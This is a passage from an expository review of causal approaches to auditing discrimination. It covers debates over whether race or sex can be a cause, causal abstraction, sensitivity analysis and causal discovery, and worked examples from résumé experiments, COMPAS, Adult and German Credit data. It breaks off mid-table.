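Treating the effect of changing a name as the effect of changing race is plausible if employers respond to race in the same way however it appears in an application. It fails if a change of race would also alter the applicant's schools or previous jobs, and employers respond to those changes differently than to a change of name. An experimenter who claims only that the name affected callbacks does not need this assumption. Whether race can be a cause at all is a separate, conceptual question.

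A swap is the better test of how a recruiter or model treats applicants' files, because it requires no theory of how applicants came to have them. But it can miss discrimination that works through the rest of the file. For instance, if a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, it would apply that penalty whichever name was on the résumé. An auditor could change the college as well, but would then have to decide which other college makes a fair comparison. To claim that the new résumé is the one the applicant would have had as a white person, the auditor would need a causal model of how race affects where people study, and a critic could dispute that model.

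## Conceptual analysis: whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

A résumé experiment shows how employers respond to a name. Reporting the result as an effect of race assumes that race can be a cause. Some statisticians, legal scholars and philosophers reject that assumption, including several who think discrimination is widespread. If they are right, a causal diagram should not have an arrow from race or sex to a decision, whatever the data show.

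### "No causation without manipulation"

In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland argued that only something that could be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. In the framework he shared with Donald Rubin, the effect of a treatment on a person u is

Effect = Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

Here Yₜ(u) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y꜀(u) is the outcome the same person would have without it. Both must be possible. A patient could take a drug or not, but Holland thought that nobody could change a person's race and still have the same person to compare. He concluded that statements about race as a cause are only statements about associations.

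Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem with timing. If race begins to affect people at birth, then their schooling, work history and way of speaking all come after the supposed treatment. Controlling for them removes part of race's effect, but without those controls an analyst cannot separate race from its consequences over a lifetime.

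Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, and the philosopher Clark Glymour both rejected Holland's restriction. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) summarizes their view as the claim that being unable to manipulate something is no reason to deny that it is a cause. The economist James Heckman likewise accused Holland of confusing the practical problem of estimating an effect with the theoretical problem of defining it. For example, no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but everyone understands what that experiment would involve.

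Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, also uses the smoking example, but thinks race raises the harder question of whether it can vary independently of a person's other characteristics. If two groups differed in every respect, comparing them could not show whether group membership caused an outcome or merely indicated what kind of person would have it.

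A manipulation can also be conceivable but irrelevant. Weinberger discusses a thought experiment in which a scientist alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. The thought experiment would not help a rejected job applicant show discrimination, because someone who had lived such a different life would probably never have applied for the job.

### The modularity objection

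Hu and Kohler-Hausmann build their objection on this problem of independence. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal graphs require modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal relation while the others stay as they are.
2. Many supposed effects of sex or race are part of what sex or race is.
3. Changing part of what a category is may change the category itself, along with its other effects.
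4. Therefore, no causal graph can isolate the effect of sex or race alone.

Calculating the direct effect of sex on admission in the Berkeley graph requires modularity. For the mathematics department, an analyst imagines that everyone applies there, then compares the admission rate if all applicants reported being men with the rate if all reported being women. This removes the arrow from sex to department and assumes that the arrow from sex to decision stays the same. Pearl's methods depend on this assumption, so his followers have little reason to dispute it.

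Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to explain the second premise. Attending Mass on Sunday, accepting papal infallibility and believing in the resurrection of Christ are part of what Catholicism is, but a researcher might draw them as effects of being Catholic. Under modularity, every Catholic could then start attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and its other effects. Sex is similar, they argue. Mathematics departments attract more men than women, and people associate mathematics with men. They see such patterns as part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society.

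A constitutive explanation differs from a causal one. If a wine glass breaks when a spoon strikes it, the blow is the cause, but Kohler-Hausmann points out that the glass's fragility, which consists in its molecular structure, also explains the break. Causes come before their effects, whereas constituents exist at the same time as the thing they make up. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties, so it would be a mistake to study the result as though it were still water.

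To support the second premise, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. They think this would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is. It would be wrong in that way if society sorted people by their earlobes, for example by steering those with attached earlobes away from mathematics. They infer that the social arrangements that make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong are the same ones that causal graphs represent as separate effects of sex.

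This is a good argument about why sex discrimination is wrong, but it does not show that a causal graph misrepresents how a decision came about. An investigator can establish that a match started a fire, even though whether the fire counts as arson depends on the law and on someone's intentions.

The third premise is most persuasive when a hypothetical change would affect a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can stop attending Mass and remain Catholic, and that a researcher could describe such a person to an employer. But they worry that Catholicism itself would change if all Catholics stopped attending. Kohler-Hausmann raises this concern about VanderWeele and Robinson's proposal to estimate the racial gap in health that would remain if Black families had the same distribution of family and neighborhood socioeconomic status as white families. She asks why the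 relation between race and health would stay the same in such a different society.

A résumé experiment doesn't need this assumption, because it changes a few thousand documents and leaves the rest of society as it is. The Berkeley calculation is more vulnerable, because if as many women as men had applied to study mathematics, the department might have come to see female applicants differently. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking, for each application separately, whether the committee would have decided differently if the same file had reported a different sex.

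### Constitutive diagrams and social explanation

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal graphs of this kind with constitutive diagrams that show the practices, beliefs and social relations that make up a category. A diagram of sex for the Berkeley case might include expectations about careers and the association of mathematics with men. An auditor could then ask whether admissions committees acted on any of these elements, and whether it was wrong to do so. Kohler-Hausmann similarly defines discrimination as an action that "acts on or reproduces an aspect of the category" in a morally objectionable way.

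She still accepts résumé experiments as evidence of discrimination. She argues that they persuade people because most already believe that Black and white applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiments isolate race. She applies similar reasoning to Arcidiacono's estimate that being white would raise an Asian-American applicant's chance of getting into Harvard. In her view, even if the estimate is correct, it does not settle whether Harvard did anything wrong.

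US courts often test for sex discrimination by asking whether an employer would have treated a worker differently if the worker's sex alone had been different. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, 2020) criticizes this test. Suppose an employer fires a man for wearing a dress. If the court imagines a woman in the same dress, the employer would not object. If it imagines a woman who also defies expectations about clothing, the employer might fire her too. Both comparisons change the worker's sex, and the facts of the case do not determine which is correct. The parties in *Bostock*, a US Supreme Court case about gay and transgender workers, disagreed over a similar choice.

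Dembroff and colleagues would ask three other questions:

- What do people expect of men and women?
- Do those expectations explain the employer's decision?
- If so, is the decision wrong in the way that the law prohibits?

This approach can detect discrimination that a test based on changing a worker's sex would miss. In one example, an employer fires men and women alike for being emotive, sensitive and caring, because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. Changing a worker's sex would not prevent the firing, but the employer's attitude toward women would still explain it.

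Answering their second question still requires a causal claim. The employer might answer that he fired these workers for missing deadlines. To refute him, a critic would need evidence that he would have kept them if they had missed the same deadlines without showing those qualities. Dembroff and colleagues themselves consider hypothetical comparisons useful for discovering what people expect of each sex.

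They also give the example of Gideon, a father who won't let Oona watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". They think the explanation is what society expects of children, not Oona's age as such. Mossé and colleagues reply that this could mean either that Gideon would have let her watch if she had been an adult, with an adult's relationship to her parents, or that he would have done so if society had different expectations of children. Both are causal claims, and both have counterparts in discrimination. An employer might have hired a Black applicant if she had been white, or if being Black had a different social meaning.

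Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also do not provide a method for deciding what belongs in a category in a constitutive diagram. One auditor might consider career expectations part of what sex is, while another considers them an effect of it. Without a way to settle such disagreements, a constitutive diagram is harder to challenge than a causal graph that predicts how people will respond to a change.

### Perceived race

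In 2011, D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way around Holland's objection. They treat the employer as the unit of study and the employer's perception of an applicant's race as the treatment. An employer could receive a résumé with either a Black-sounding or a white-sounding name, so this treatment can be manipulated. It also occurs at a definite moment, when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. An analyst may control for anything that happened before then, but not for what happened afterward.

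Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the consequences with a lawsuit against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina. An expert had analyzed 20,059 traffic stop forms to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers differently after stopping them. The judge wanted the analysis to account for other factors, such as how drivers behaved toward the deputies. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, controlling for that behavior could be a mistake, because a deputy might have provoked it after seeing that the driver was Latino.

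Kohler-Hausmann objects that this approach only moves the original problem into the decision-maker's mind. An employer who knows that the city's schools are segregated may value a high school diploma less when the applicant has a Black-sounding name, so the employer does not see two candidates who differ only in race. Mossé and colleagues cite evidence, which Hu summarized in 2024, that a name can change how people interpret an applicant's university, hometown and work experience. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, point out that this dispute matters for legal cases. Researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their race, so their estimates could establish or discredit claims in court.

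This objection undermines the experiments' claims about the effect of race "alone", but not their claims about the total effect of a name. Suppose employers call back 12% of applicants with white-sounding names and 8% of those with Black-sounding names. Suppose also that 3 of the 4 percentage points of difference arise because employers discount the diploma after reading the name. The name causes that discount, so its total effect is still 4 points. The experiment cannot isolate the remaining point, because the researcher cannot control how employers interpret the diploma.

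A more serious limitation is that perceived race can explain only part of a disparity. Weinberger considers a graph in which race affects hiring both directly and through an applicant's qualifications. The employer's perception of race might explain the direct effect, but not why the applicant has those qualifications. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach requires some willingness to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events. Their approach is therefore better suited to auditing one employer's conduct than to explaining why two groups have unequal careers.

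### Race as a bundle or a signal

In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements such as a person's name, neighborhood and dialect, some of which a researcher can change. Slides for *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* describe this approach as only a partial solution to the problem of manipulation.

Kohler-Hausmann replies that changing one element may alter the significance of the others. Mossé and colleagues illustrate her concern by imagining a city where researchers send out so many résumés from people named Jamal that employers change their minds about how common the name is among Black people. This possibility is a reason for caution in predicting the effects of a major policy, but most experiments are too small to change employers' beliefs in this way.

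The bundle account also leaves open whether people who react to an element such as dialect are responding to race, to class or to the dialect itself.

Weinberger treats the names in résumé experiments as signals, which are informative only because employers take them as evidence of race. Random assignment removes any real connection between a name and the rest of an applicant's life, but employers do not know that the researcher chose the name at random, so they respond as if the connection still existed. The experiment therefore measures the influence of race through what employers infer from a name. Weinberger accepts that deciding whether something counts as a signal of race raises sociological and moral questions as well as causal ones.

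Weinberger also denies that this account conflicts with the view that race is a social construct. He argues that a construct can be more than the signs by which people recognize it, in which case a researcher can change a sign of race without changing race itself. Mossé and colleagues object that this would make every disputed feature, including education and social position, a sign of race rather than part of it, leaving only appearance and ancestry to make up race. In effect, Weinberger would be rejecting the second premise of the modularity objection, not showing that causal graphs can accommodate it.

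Rejecting the premise is reasonable for some features. A first name on a résumé, for example, is plausibly only a sign of race to the employer who reads it. This is less plausible for segregated housing, which shapes people's lives whether or not an employer learns their address.

### Agnosticism

In *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, Tolbert (2024) considers it reasonable to withhold judgment about whether race is a cause, because causal inference requires conditions that race may not meet. One is positivity, which requires people of each race to occur in every combination of the other relevant characteristics. According to Mossé and colleagues, Tolbert argues that race violates this condition because it is so closely tied to socioeconomic status. For example, if almost no white families live in a city's poorest neighborhoods, a researcher has too few to compare with similar Black families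 there and has to extrapolate from other places.

This is a strong objection to many observational studies of health or wealth. It has less force against experiments, because an experimenter can put any name on any résumé. Someone could therefore take no position on whether race causes poor health and still conclude that a name reduced callbacks. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) suggests a more modest use for estimates of the effects of race, as a starting point for investigating the mechanisms of racism. Policymakers could then try to change those mechanisms.

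### Causal abstraction

Mossé and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that names and schooling may be part of race, but they deny that race and its constituents must appear in the same causal model. They instead use two models at different levels of detail, and explain the idea with the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red.

The detailed model has a variable for the exact shade, which may be crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. The simple model has only red and blue. An alignment, written τ, is a rule that translates values in the detailed model into values in the simple one. Here τ translates crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue.

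An alignment is causally consistent if changing something in the detailed model and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then making the change in the simple model:

τ(result of do(shade = x)) = result of do(color = τ(x))

Suppose the researcher repaints a crimson object cyan, and the bird stops pecking. The simple model predicts the same result for a change from red to blue. The alignment passes this test for every pair of shades, so the researcher can correctly say that the bird pecks because the object is red. Now suppose another bird pecks at scarlet but not at crimson. The effect of changing an object from blue to red would depend on the shade of red, so "red" would be too crude a category to explain this bird's behavior.

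Putting shade and color in the same causal graph would violate modularity, since nobody can turn a crimson object blue and keep it crimson. The two variables can be in separate models, because modularity only has to hold within each model. Similarly, one model can contain an applicant's name, education and other attributes, while another contains only race and the employer's decision.

Perfect consistency is hard to meet, so Mossé and colleagues also allow approximate consistency, where changes that the simple model treats as the same have nearly the same effect. Existing experiments partly test whether this holds. Kline and colleagues detected no differences between names within each racial group, which supports grouping those names together. But if the gap between Latonya and Aisha in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment was not due to chance, a model that treats the two names as equivalent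 leaves out something that affected employers.

### Two alignments, two verdicts

An auditor still has to decide which attributes make up race. Mossé and colleagues note that changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may affect callbacks differently than changing "Greg" to "Jamal". The choice of attributes can therefore change which employers an audit finds discriminatory. Suppose an auditor sends employers résumés that list either Howard or a predominantly white university of similar academic standing. One employer ignores names but marks down Howard graduates. Another marks down applicants named Jamal but makes a special effort to recruit from Howard.

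| Résumé | Callback rate at the employer that marks down Howard | Callback rate at the employer that recruits from Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Greg, other university | 12% | 10% |
| Greg, Howard | 8% | 14% |
| Jamal, other university | 12% | 6% |
| Jamal, Howard | 8% | 10% |
| **Penalty if race is the name alone** | **0 points** | **4 points** |
| **Penalty if race is the name and university** | **4 points** | **0 points** |

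An alignment based only on name maps Greg to white and Jamal to Black, and keeps university as a separate variable. The auditor then compares Greg with Jamal at the same university. An alignment based on both name and university maps Greg from the other university to white, Jamal from Howard to Black, and the remaining combinations to a mixed category. The auditor then compares the white and Black résumés. For each employer, the two alignments lead to opposite conclusions from the same callback rates.

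Causal consistency does not determine which alignment to use, but it does reveal a flaw in the mixed category, which groups applicants with different callback rates. The employer that marks down Howard calls back 8% of Gregs from Howard and 12% of Jamals from the other university. If the auditor splits the category in two, both alignments reproduce every callback rate in the table.

One objection to counting the university as part of race is that it seems to let people change their race by enrolling somewhere else. Mossé and colleagues answer that an attribute can be part of race even if changing it alone is not enough to change someone's race. Critics who still think that race consists only of appearance and ancestry have other ways to object to the employer that marks down Howard graduates. They could treat the university as a proxy for race, or judge that the path from race through university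 to callback is not permissible. Much of the moral disagreement would remain, but it would be about the arrows in a causal graph instead of the definition of race.

An auditor who includes an attribute in the definition of race also does not have to change it in the experiment. For example, an auditor may consider clothing part of gender and still send a man and a woman with identical résumés to job interviews in skirts, because she believes employers should treat men in skirts as they treat women in skirts. Similarly, an auditor who counts university as part of race might keep it the same to test how employers treat Black graduates of predominantly white universities. Some of the résumés may match few real people, but the comparison can still be useful if those people deserve equal treatment.

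Such comparisons are better at showing that discrimination exists than at ruling it out. As Mossé and colleagues point out, an auditor who reports that race has no effect must assume that no other relevant comparison would reveal one.

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) raises a more basic doubt about searching for the right comparison. It imagines Jamal, a student with a grade point average of 3.7 at a predominantly Black high school. His white counterpart could be a student at the same school with the same average, a student at the same school with a 3.9, to reflect the gap between Black and white students there, or a student at a nearby, mostly white school with a 3.82, to reflect the national gap. All three versions have some factual basis, and the causal graph does not determine which is fairest to Jamal. The essay concludes that people judge outcomes unfair first and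 then choose a causal model to match, so it questions what causal reasoning adds.

An audit can add information that the auditor did not have when making the moral judgment. Someone may be certain that Greg and Jamal deserve the same chance with the same record, but not know whether a particular employer gives it to them. The employer in the table recruits from Howard but also marks down applicants named Jamal. The auditor could not know this from moral conviction alone. Comparing only Greg from the other university with Jamal from Howard would not show it either, because both receive callbacks 10% of the time.

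## Reanalysis: how verdicts change under rival causal models

Critics of an audit often accept its data but reject its causal model. An analyst can test whether that objection matters by repeating the audit under the critic's model. If the verdict stays the same, the two sides don't need to settle their dispute about the model. If it changes, the verdict depends on an assumption they dispute.

### Satisfying several models at once

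*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to avoid choosing between causal models. In 2017, Chris Russell and colleagues proposed training a predictor to be approximately fair under several hand-built models at once.

The earlier example of an employer's test shows why the fairness can only be approximate. One auditor believes that belonging to a religion lowers scores by 10 points, and another believes that it lowers them by 2. Counterfactual fairness would require a pass mark for members that is 10 points below the one for non-members under the first model, and 2 points below it under the second. The employer could compromise by setting the pass mark at 49 for members and 55 for non-members. Under the first model, this still wrongs members who score 45 to 48, because as non-members they would have scored 55 to 58 and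 passed. Under the second, it favors members who score 49 to 52, because as non-members they would have scored 51 to 54 and failed.

A compromise like this limits the damage if either auditor is right, but it requires a short list of models. A hidden confounder could have any strength, so nobody can list all the possibilities.

### Turning an assumption into a range

Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a result changes as the analyst relaxes an untested assumption. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace it back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. In its usual form, it has four steps:

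1. Choose a strength for the hidden confounder.
2. Estimate the effect again on that assumption.
3. Repeat this for a range of strengths, and find the one at which the effect could be zero.
4. Ask someone who knows the setting whether so strong a confounder is plausible.

On the employer's test, members average 10 points less than non-members, and one member scored 52, missing the pass mark of 55. Suppose regional differences in schooling explain c points of the gap. Membership itself then lowers scores by 10 − c points. As a non-member, this applicant would have scored 62 − c, and would have passed if c is 7 or less.

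To judge whether c could be higher, suppose that 70% of members and 20% of non-members grew up in regions with poor schools. If growing up there lowers scores by d points, then c = d × (0.7 − 0.2), so c exceeds 7 only if d exceeds 14. The second auditor, who attributes 8 points to region, would have to defend a value of 16 for d. If education researchers put d between 4 and 10, the applicant would have scored between 57 and 60 as a non-member. The verdict then does not change, even though nobody knows the exact effect of membership.

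The last step requires outside knowledge because every value of c fits the recorded scores equally well. The result is a range of answers, each based on an assumption that a critic can dispute.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied this approach to the law school data from the earlier test of counterfactual fairness. Their predictor of first-year grades used only the parts of applicants' earlier grades and test scores that race did not explain. Calculating those parts correctly requires that no hidden factor influence both earlier grades and test scores. The researchers relaxed this assumption by letting the two unexplained parts have a correlation p. For each value of p, they generated every student's counterfactual record and measured how far the predictions moved:

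CFU = (1/n) × Σ (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ′)²

CFU stands for counterfactual unfairness, ŷᵢ is the prediction for student i's real record, and ŷᵢ′ is the prediction for the counterfactual one. If p is zero, the two predictions are the same and CFU is zero.

The counterfactually fair predictor's unfairness rose as p moved away from zero, but always stayed below the scores of two ordinary predictors, one that used all the data and one that left out only race. However, the comparison is biased in its favor because the researchers scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from its own, not by how much their predictions changed with race. A second test, on a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, produced a similar pattern.

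*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends the method to effects along separate paths, with upper and lower bounds for direct, indirect and spurious effects. In its example, a model predicts prison sentences from the offense and the defendant's criminal history, but the data do not include the defendant's housing, family background or birthplace. The analyst chooses a number Γ, where 1 means no hidden confounding and higher values allow more of it. If the whole range between the bounds for the direct effect of race lies on one side of zero at every plausible Γ, the finding of direct discrimination holds up. If the range includes zero at some plausible Γ, hidden factors could explain the finding.

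### Which fairness measures are most fragile

Associational criteria need no causal model of the disparity, but they do assume that the records are sound. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, used causal graphs to represent three ways in which this assumption can fail:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters, as when an auditor uses convictions to measure crime.
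- The records may leave out part of the population, such as people whom a bank refused a loan.
- The organization's own policies may affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default.

The researchers trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets and calculated how far each fairness measure could be from the truth at different levels of error. On average, demographic parity was the most robust. Predictive parity, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group, was the most fragile.

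Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in a group re-offend, according to the records. A test flags 16 of those 20 as high-risk, along with 16 of the other 80. Now suppose that five of the 100 records are wrong, but nobody knows which.

| Measure | Recorded value | Possible values if five records are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone whom the test flags | 32% | 32% |
| Share of non-offenders whom the test flags | 20% | 15% to 25% |
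| Share of re-offenders whom the test misses | 20% | 0% to 36% |
| Share of flagged people who re-offend | 50% | 34% to 66% |

Demographic parity compares groups on the first measure, which does not depend on who re-offends, so errors in the re-offending records cannot affect it. Predictive parity uses the last measure. All five errors could be among the 32 people the test flagged, which would raise or lower the result by 16 percentage points. Equalized odds uses the two middle measures, and Fawkes and colleagues score it by the larger gap, so it is less robust than either measure alone.

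The share of re-offenders whom the test misses is also very uncertain in this example, because so few people re-offend. The ranking of measures by robustness varied between the real datasets too. In German Credit, a set of loan records, and in several sets of student records, the least robust measures tended to be the share of positive cases missed and the accuracy of negative predictions.

Several small data problems can together make a fairness measure useless. On Adult, a widely used set of US census records, the researchers allowed up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds could then violate it as badly as possible. The worst case assumes that every error falls where it does the most damage, so the true violation is probably much smaller.

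Demographic parity is robust to wrong outcomes only because it doesn't use outcomes at all, so its robustness is a weak reason to prefer it. An auditor who wants to know whether a test makes more mistakes about one group still needs a measure that uses the outcome.

Adding assumptions can narrow a range but also make it misleading. Suppose that 100 people re-offend and a test had flagged 80 of them. If the police catch half of the re-offenders at random, about 40 of the 50 they catch will be people the test flagged. The flagged share of recorded re-offenders stays at about 80%, however many crimes go undetected. If the police watch flagged people more closely, they might catch 48 of them and 2 of the others, which would raise the recorded share to 96%. Fawkes and colleagues found the same contrast in data on the COMPAS score. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible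 and add more to see which ones produce the result.

### Causal graphs inferred from data

Sensitivity analysis usually starts from a causal graph the analyst has drawn. Some auditors instead use causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers the graph from data. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs, so nobody could compare them all by hand.

Discovery algorithms look for patterns of independence. Suppose that religion (A) and hiring (Ŷ) are associated in general but unrelated among people with the same education (X). Three graphs predict this pattern:

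A → X → Ŷ

A ← X ← Ŷ

A ← X → Ŷ

A fourth graph, A → X ← Ŷ, predicts the opposite, because it makes education a collider. An algorithm can therefore rule out the fourth graph but cannot choose among the first three. As Chikahara (2026) explains in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, the usual output is a graph in which some connections have no direction.

Causal discovery algorithms also differ in their methods and assumptions. PC tests for independence directly, while GES searches for the graph with the best statistical score. Both assume that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones. FCI drops that assumption, so it leaves more connections undecided.

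In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared graphs produced by causal discovery algorithms with one they had drawn up with a medical expert. They used data on 299 patients with heart failure to study how a patient's sex affected the risk of death. The expert graph had 27 connections. ICA-LiNGAM found the most, 10, while PC and FCI found 7 each and GES found 6.

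| Effect of sex on death | Expert graph | FCI graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both effects changed sign, but this is weak evidence that the choice of graph matters. Under the expert graph, the standard deviations of both estimates were above 39%. Neither estimate of the direct effect was distinguishable from zero, so an auditor could not responsibly have reported a direct effect in either direction.

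The other variables also had different roles across the graphs. In the expert graph, conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure were mediators between sex and death. In the analysis based on FCI, every variable except ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, was a source of spurious effects. That is hard to believe, since diabetes cannot influence a patient's sex. The association could still be partly spurious if men and women reach the hospital for different reasons, but the analyst would have to argue for that. The expert graph has problems too, since it relies on one expert and the medical literature and contains cycles, which the standard methods do not allow.

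Zanna and colleagues ran three algorithms on the Adult data, where the outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. PC produced a direct arrow from sex to income, along with indirect paths through marital status, working hours and other variables. GES also produced a direct arrow from sex to income, but no directed path from race to income. FCI left the influence of both sex and race unresolved, and marital status was the only personal characteristic with a fully directed path to income.

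An auditor who had run only GES might have reported that race does not affect income. Comparing GES with FCI shows how much that conclusion would depend on assuming no hidden common causes. This assumption is implausible for income because the data omit inherited wealth and unequal access to good schools. The three graphs therefore do not deserve equal weight, and Zanna and colleagues do not claim that they do.

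Even a single algorithm can leave more than one causal graph possible. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied GES to the Adult data and got a graph with two undirected connections, one of them between gender and occupation. They simulated new data from two versions of the graph and tested how leaving some features out of a classifier affects the difference between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women it identifies.

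When the arrow ran from gender to occupation, leaving out working hours and marital status increased this difference by 0.15, while leaving out education, relationship and age reduced it by up to 0.13. With the arrow reversed, every omission the researchers tried reduced the difference, so a developer who relied on that graph would conclude that dropping features is safe. Monjezi and colleagues defend the reversed arrow by arguing that occupations shape how society perceives gender. That may be true of society, but the records describe individuals, and a person's job does not normally determine their sex.

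### Auditing across many graphs

Valério and colleagues do this kind of comparison systematically. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and keep every graph consistent with the algorithm's output. For each graph, they estimate a structural causal model and calculate what a classifier would have predicted for each person if that person had belonged to the other group. They then report how often predictions change, with an interval that covers the results from the different graphs.

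The auditor can also impose constraints, such as forbidding an arrow. In one test, the researchers simulated 1,000 people, each with a group membership and two other features, and trained classifiers on those two features. The table shows, for one type of classifier, how many unfavorable predictions became favorable when the researchers switched people to the other group.

| Constraint on the graph | Predictions that changed | 95% interval |
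|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 68% |
| Nothing influences group membership | 60% | 50% to 71% |
| Membership has no direct effect on feature 1 | 0.3% | 0% to 5% |
| Membership has no direct effect on feature 2 | 19% | 0% to 64% |

Without constraints, the average of 21% may not be close to the rate implied by any single graph. The algorithm produced 327 graphs without constraints and 109, a third as many, when no variable was allowed to influence membership. If a third of the 327 graphs imply a rate of about 60% and the rest imply a rate near zero, the average would be about 20%. An auditor should therefore look at the results for individual graphs as well as the average.

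The intervals in the second and third rows are fairly narrow but support opposite verdicts. They cover only the uncertainty that remains after the auditor has chosen a constraint, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the constraint is right.

The same caution applies to the researchers' tests on real data. They examined classifiers that predict re-offending from the COMPAS records without using race. With race, age and sex placed before all other variables in the causal order, changing defendants from white to Black turned between 27% and 42% of low-risk predictions into high-risk ones, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, both ends of the interval were 28.8%. This overstates how certain an audit of real defendants can be, because the method assumes that there are no hidden variables, such as how heavily the police patrol a neighborhood. The interval therefore leaves out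 what may be the largest source of doubt.

Without constraints, the method found little sign of discrimination against women in the Adult data, but with great uncertainty. Once the researchers placed sex, race, age and native country first in the causal order, it found discrimination with high confidence, although the discovered graphs agreed less with one another. Valério and colleagues suggest that growing disagreement is a sign that the data do not support a constraint. That reading would be a mistake here, because people have a sex and an age before they have an occupation, whatever pattern an algorithm finds.

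Chikahara uses the set of possible graphs to train a fairer predictor. The method lists the variables that might influence the protected attribute in any remaining graph, calculates the predictor's unfairness for each possibility, and penalizes the highest value. This resembles Russell's approach, except that an algorithm supplies the models. The method draws arrows between clusters of variables instead of individual ones to reduce the number of uncertain arrows. It assumes there are no hidden confounders.

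### Causal perception and the German Credit test

José Álvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri see rival models as a lasting feature of decisions about people, and do not think that researchers should always try to merge them into one. They use the term causal perception for what happens when two people interpret the same information through different causal models and therefore expect different things. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions that two people's models imply after the same intervention, d a measure of distance, and ε a threshold. Causal perception occurs when

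d(P₁, P₂) > ε

When two people disagree about a causal model, the disagreement is structural if they draw different graphs, and parametric if they draw the same graph but give its arrows different strengths.

Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, carried out the first test of this idea, using 1,000 applicants from the German Credit data. He built two models of whether an applicant is a good credit risk, estimated them on 700 applicants, and applied them to the other 300. Both models included sex, age, finances and details of the loan. Their graphs differed only in that one had a direct arrow from sex to credit risk. He then used each model separately to approve every applicant with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

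| | With the direct arrow | Without the direct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a good risk above a bad one | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Gap between women and men | −0.594 | −0.170 |

The two models were almost equally accurate, and only slightly better than guessing, but they reached different decisions on 65 of the 300 applicants.

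The cutoff helps explain why one arrow mattered so much. In the first model, being a man multiplies the odds of being a good risk by about 1.5, so a woman with a 66% chance would have a 74% chance as a man. Because about 70% of applicants are good risks, many predictions are likely to fall near the 70% cutoff, where a difference of this size decides who gets a loan.

Each model made its own decisions, so the two gaps describe two lenders who treated the same applicants differently. The experiment shows how a decision-maker's causal beliefs can affect who gets a loan, but it does not produce rival verdicts on one lender. Demographic parity depends only on the decisions, so two auditors who examined the same 300 decisions would calculate the same gap even if they believed in different graphs. To produce rival verdicts, an analyst would have to keep one lender's decisions fixed and estimate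 a causal quantity, such as the direct effect of sex, under each graph.

Álvarez also tested a disagreement about how strong an effect is. He kept the arrow from sex but reduced its weight from 0.383 to 0.003, a value within the original estimate's margin of error. On one measure of distance, this moved the predictions for men further than removing the arrow did. A likely reason is that he re-estimated the whole model after removing the arrow, so other parts could adjust, but changed only the one weight here.

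Whether two models count as disagreeing depends on how the analyst measures distance. When Álvarez removed the arrow and set everyone's sex to the same value, he found causal perception with two of his three measures but not with the third, using a threshold of 0.1. He recommends reporting all three.

Deleting an arrow from a graph also does not necessarily stop sex from influencing predictions. When Álvarez replaced the simple outcome model with a more flexible one, setting everyone's sex to male instead of female changed the predictions more in the model without the arrow than in the model with it. The flexible model had partly recovered the influence of sex through finances and loan details. The German Credit data also record sex and marital status in a single field, so the variable for sex is imprecise.

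### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people who reach different verdicts may disagree about values, the causal graph, missing variables or the size of an effect. Zanna and colleagues warn against confusing these disputes, because different evidence bears on each.

| Dispute | Example in lending | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
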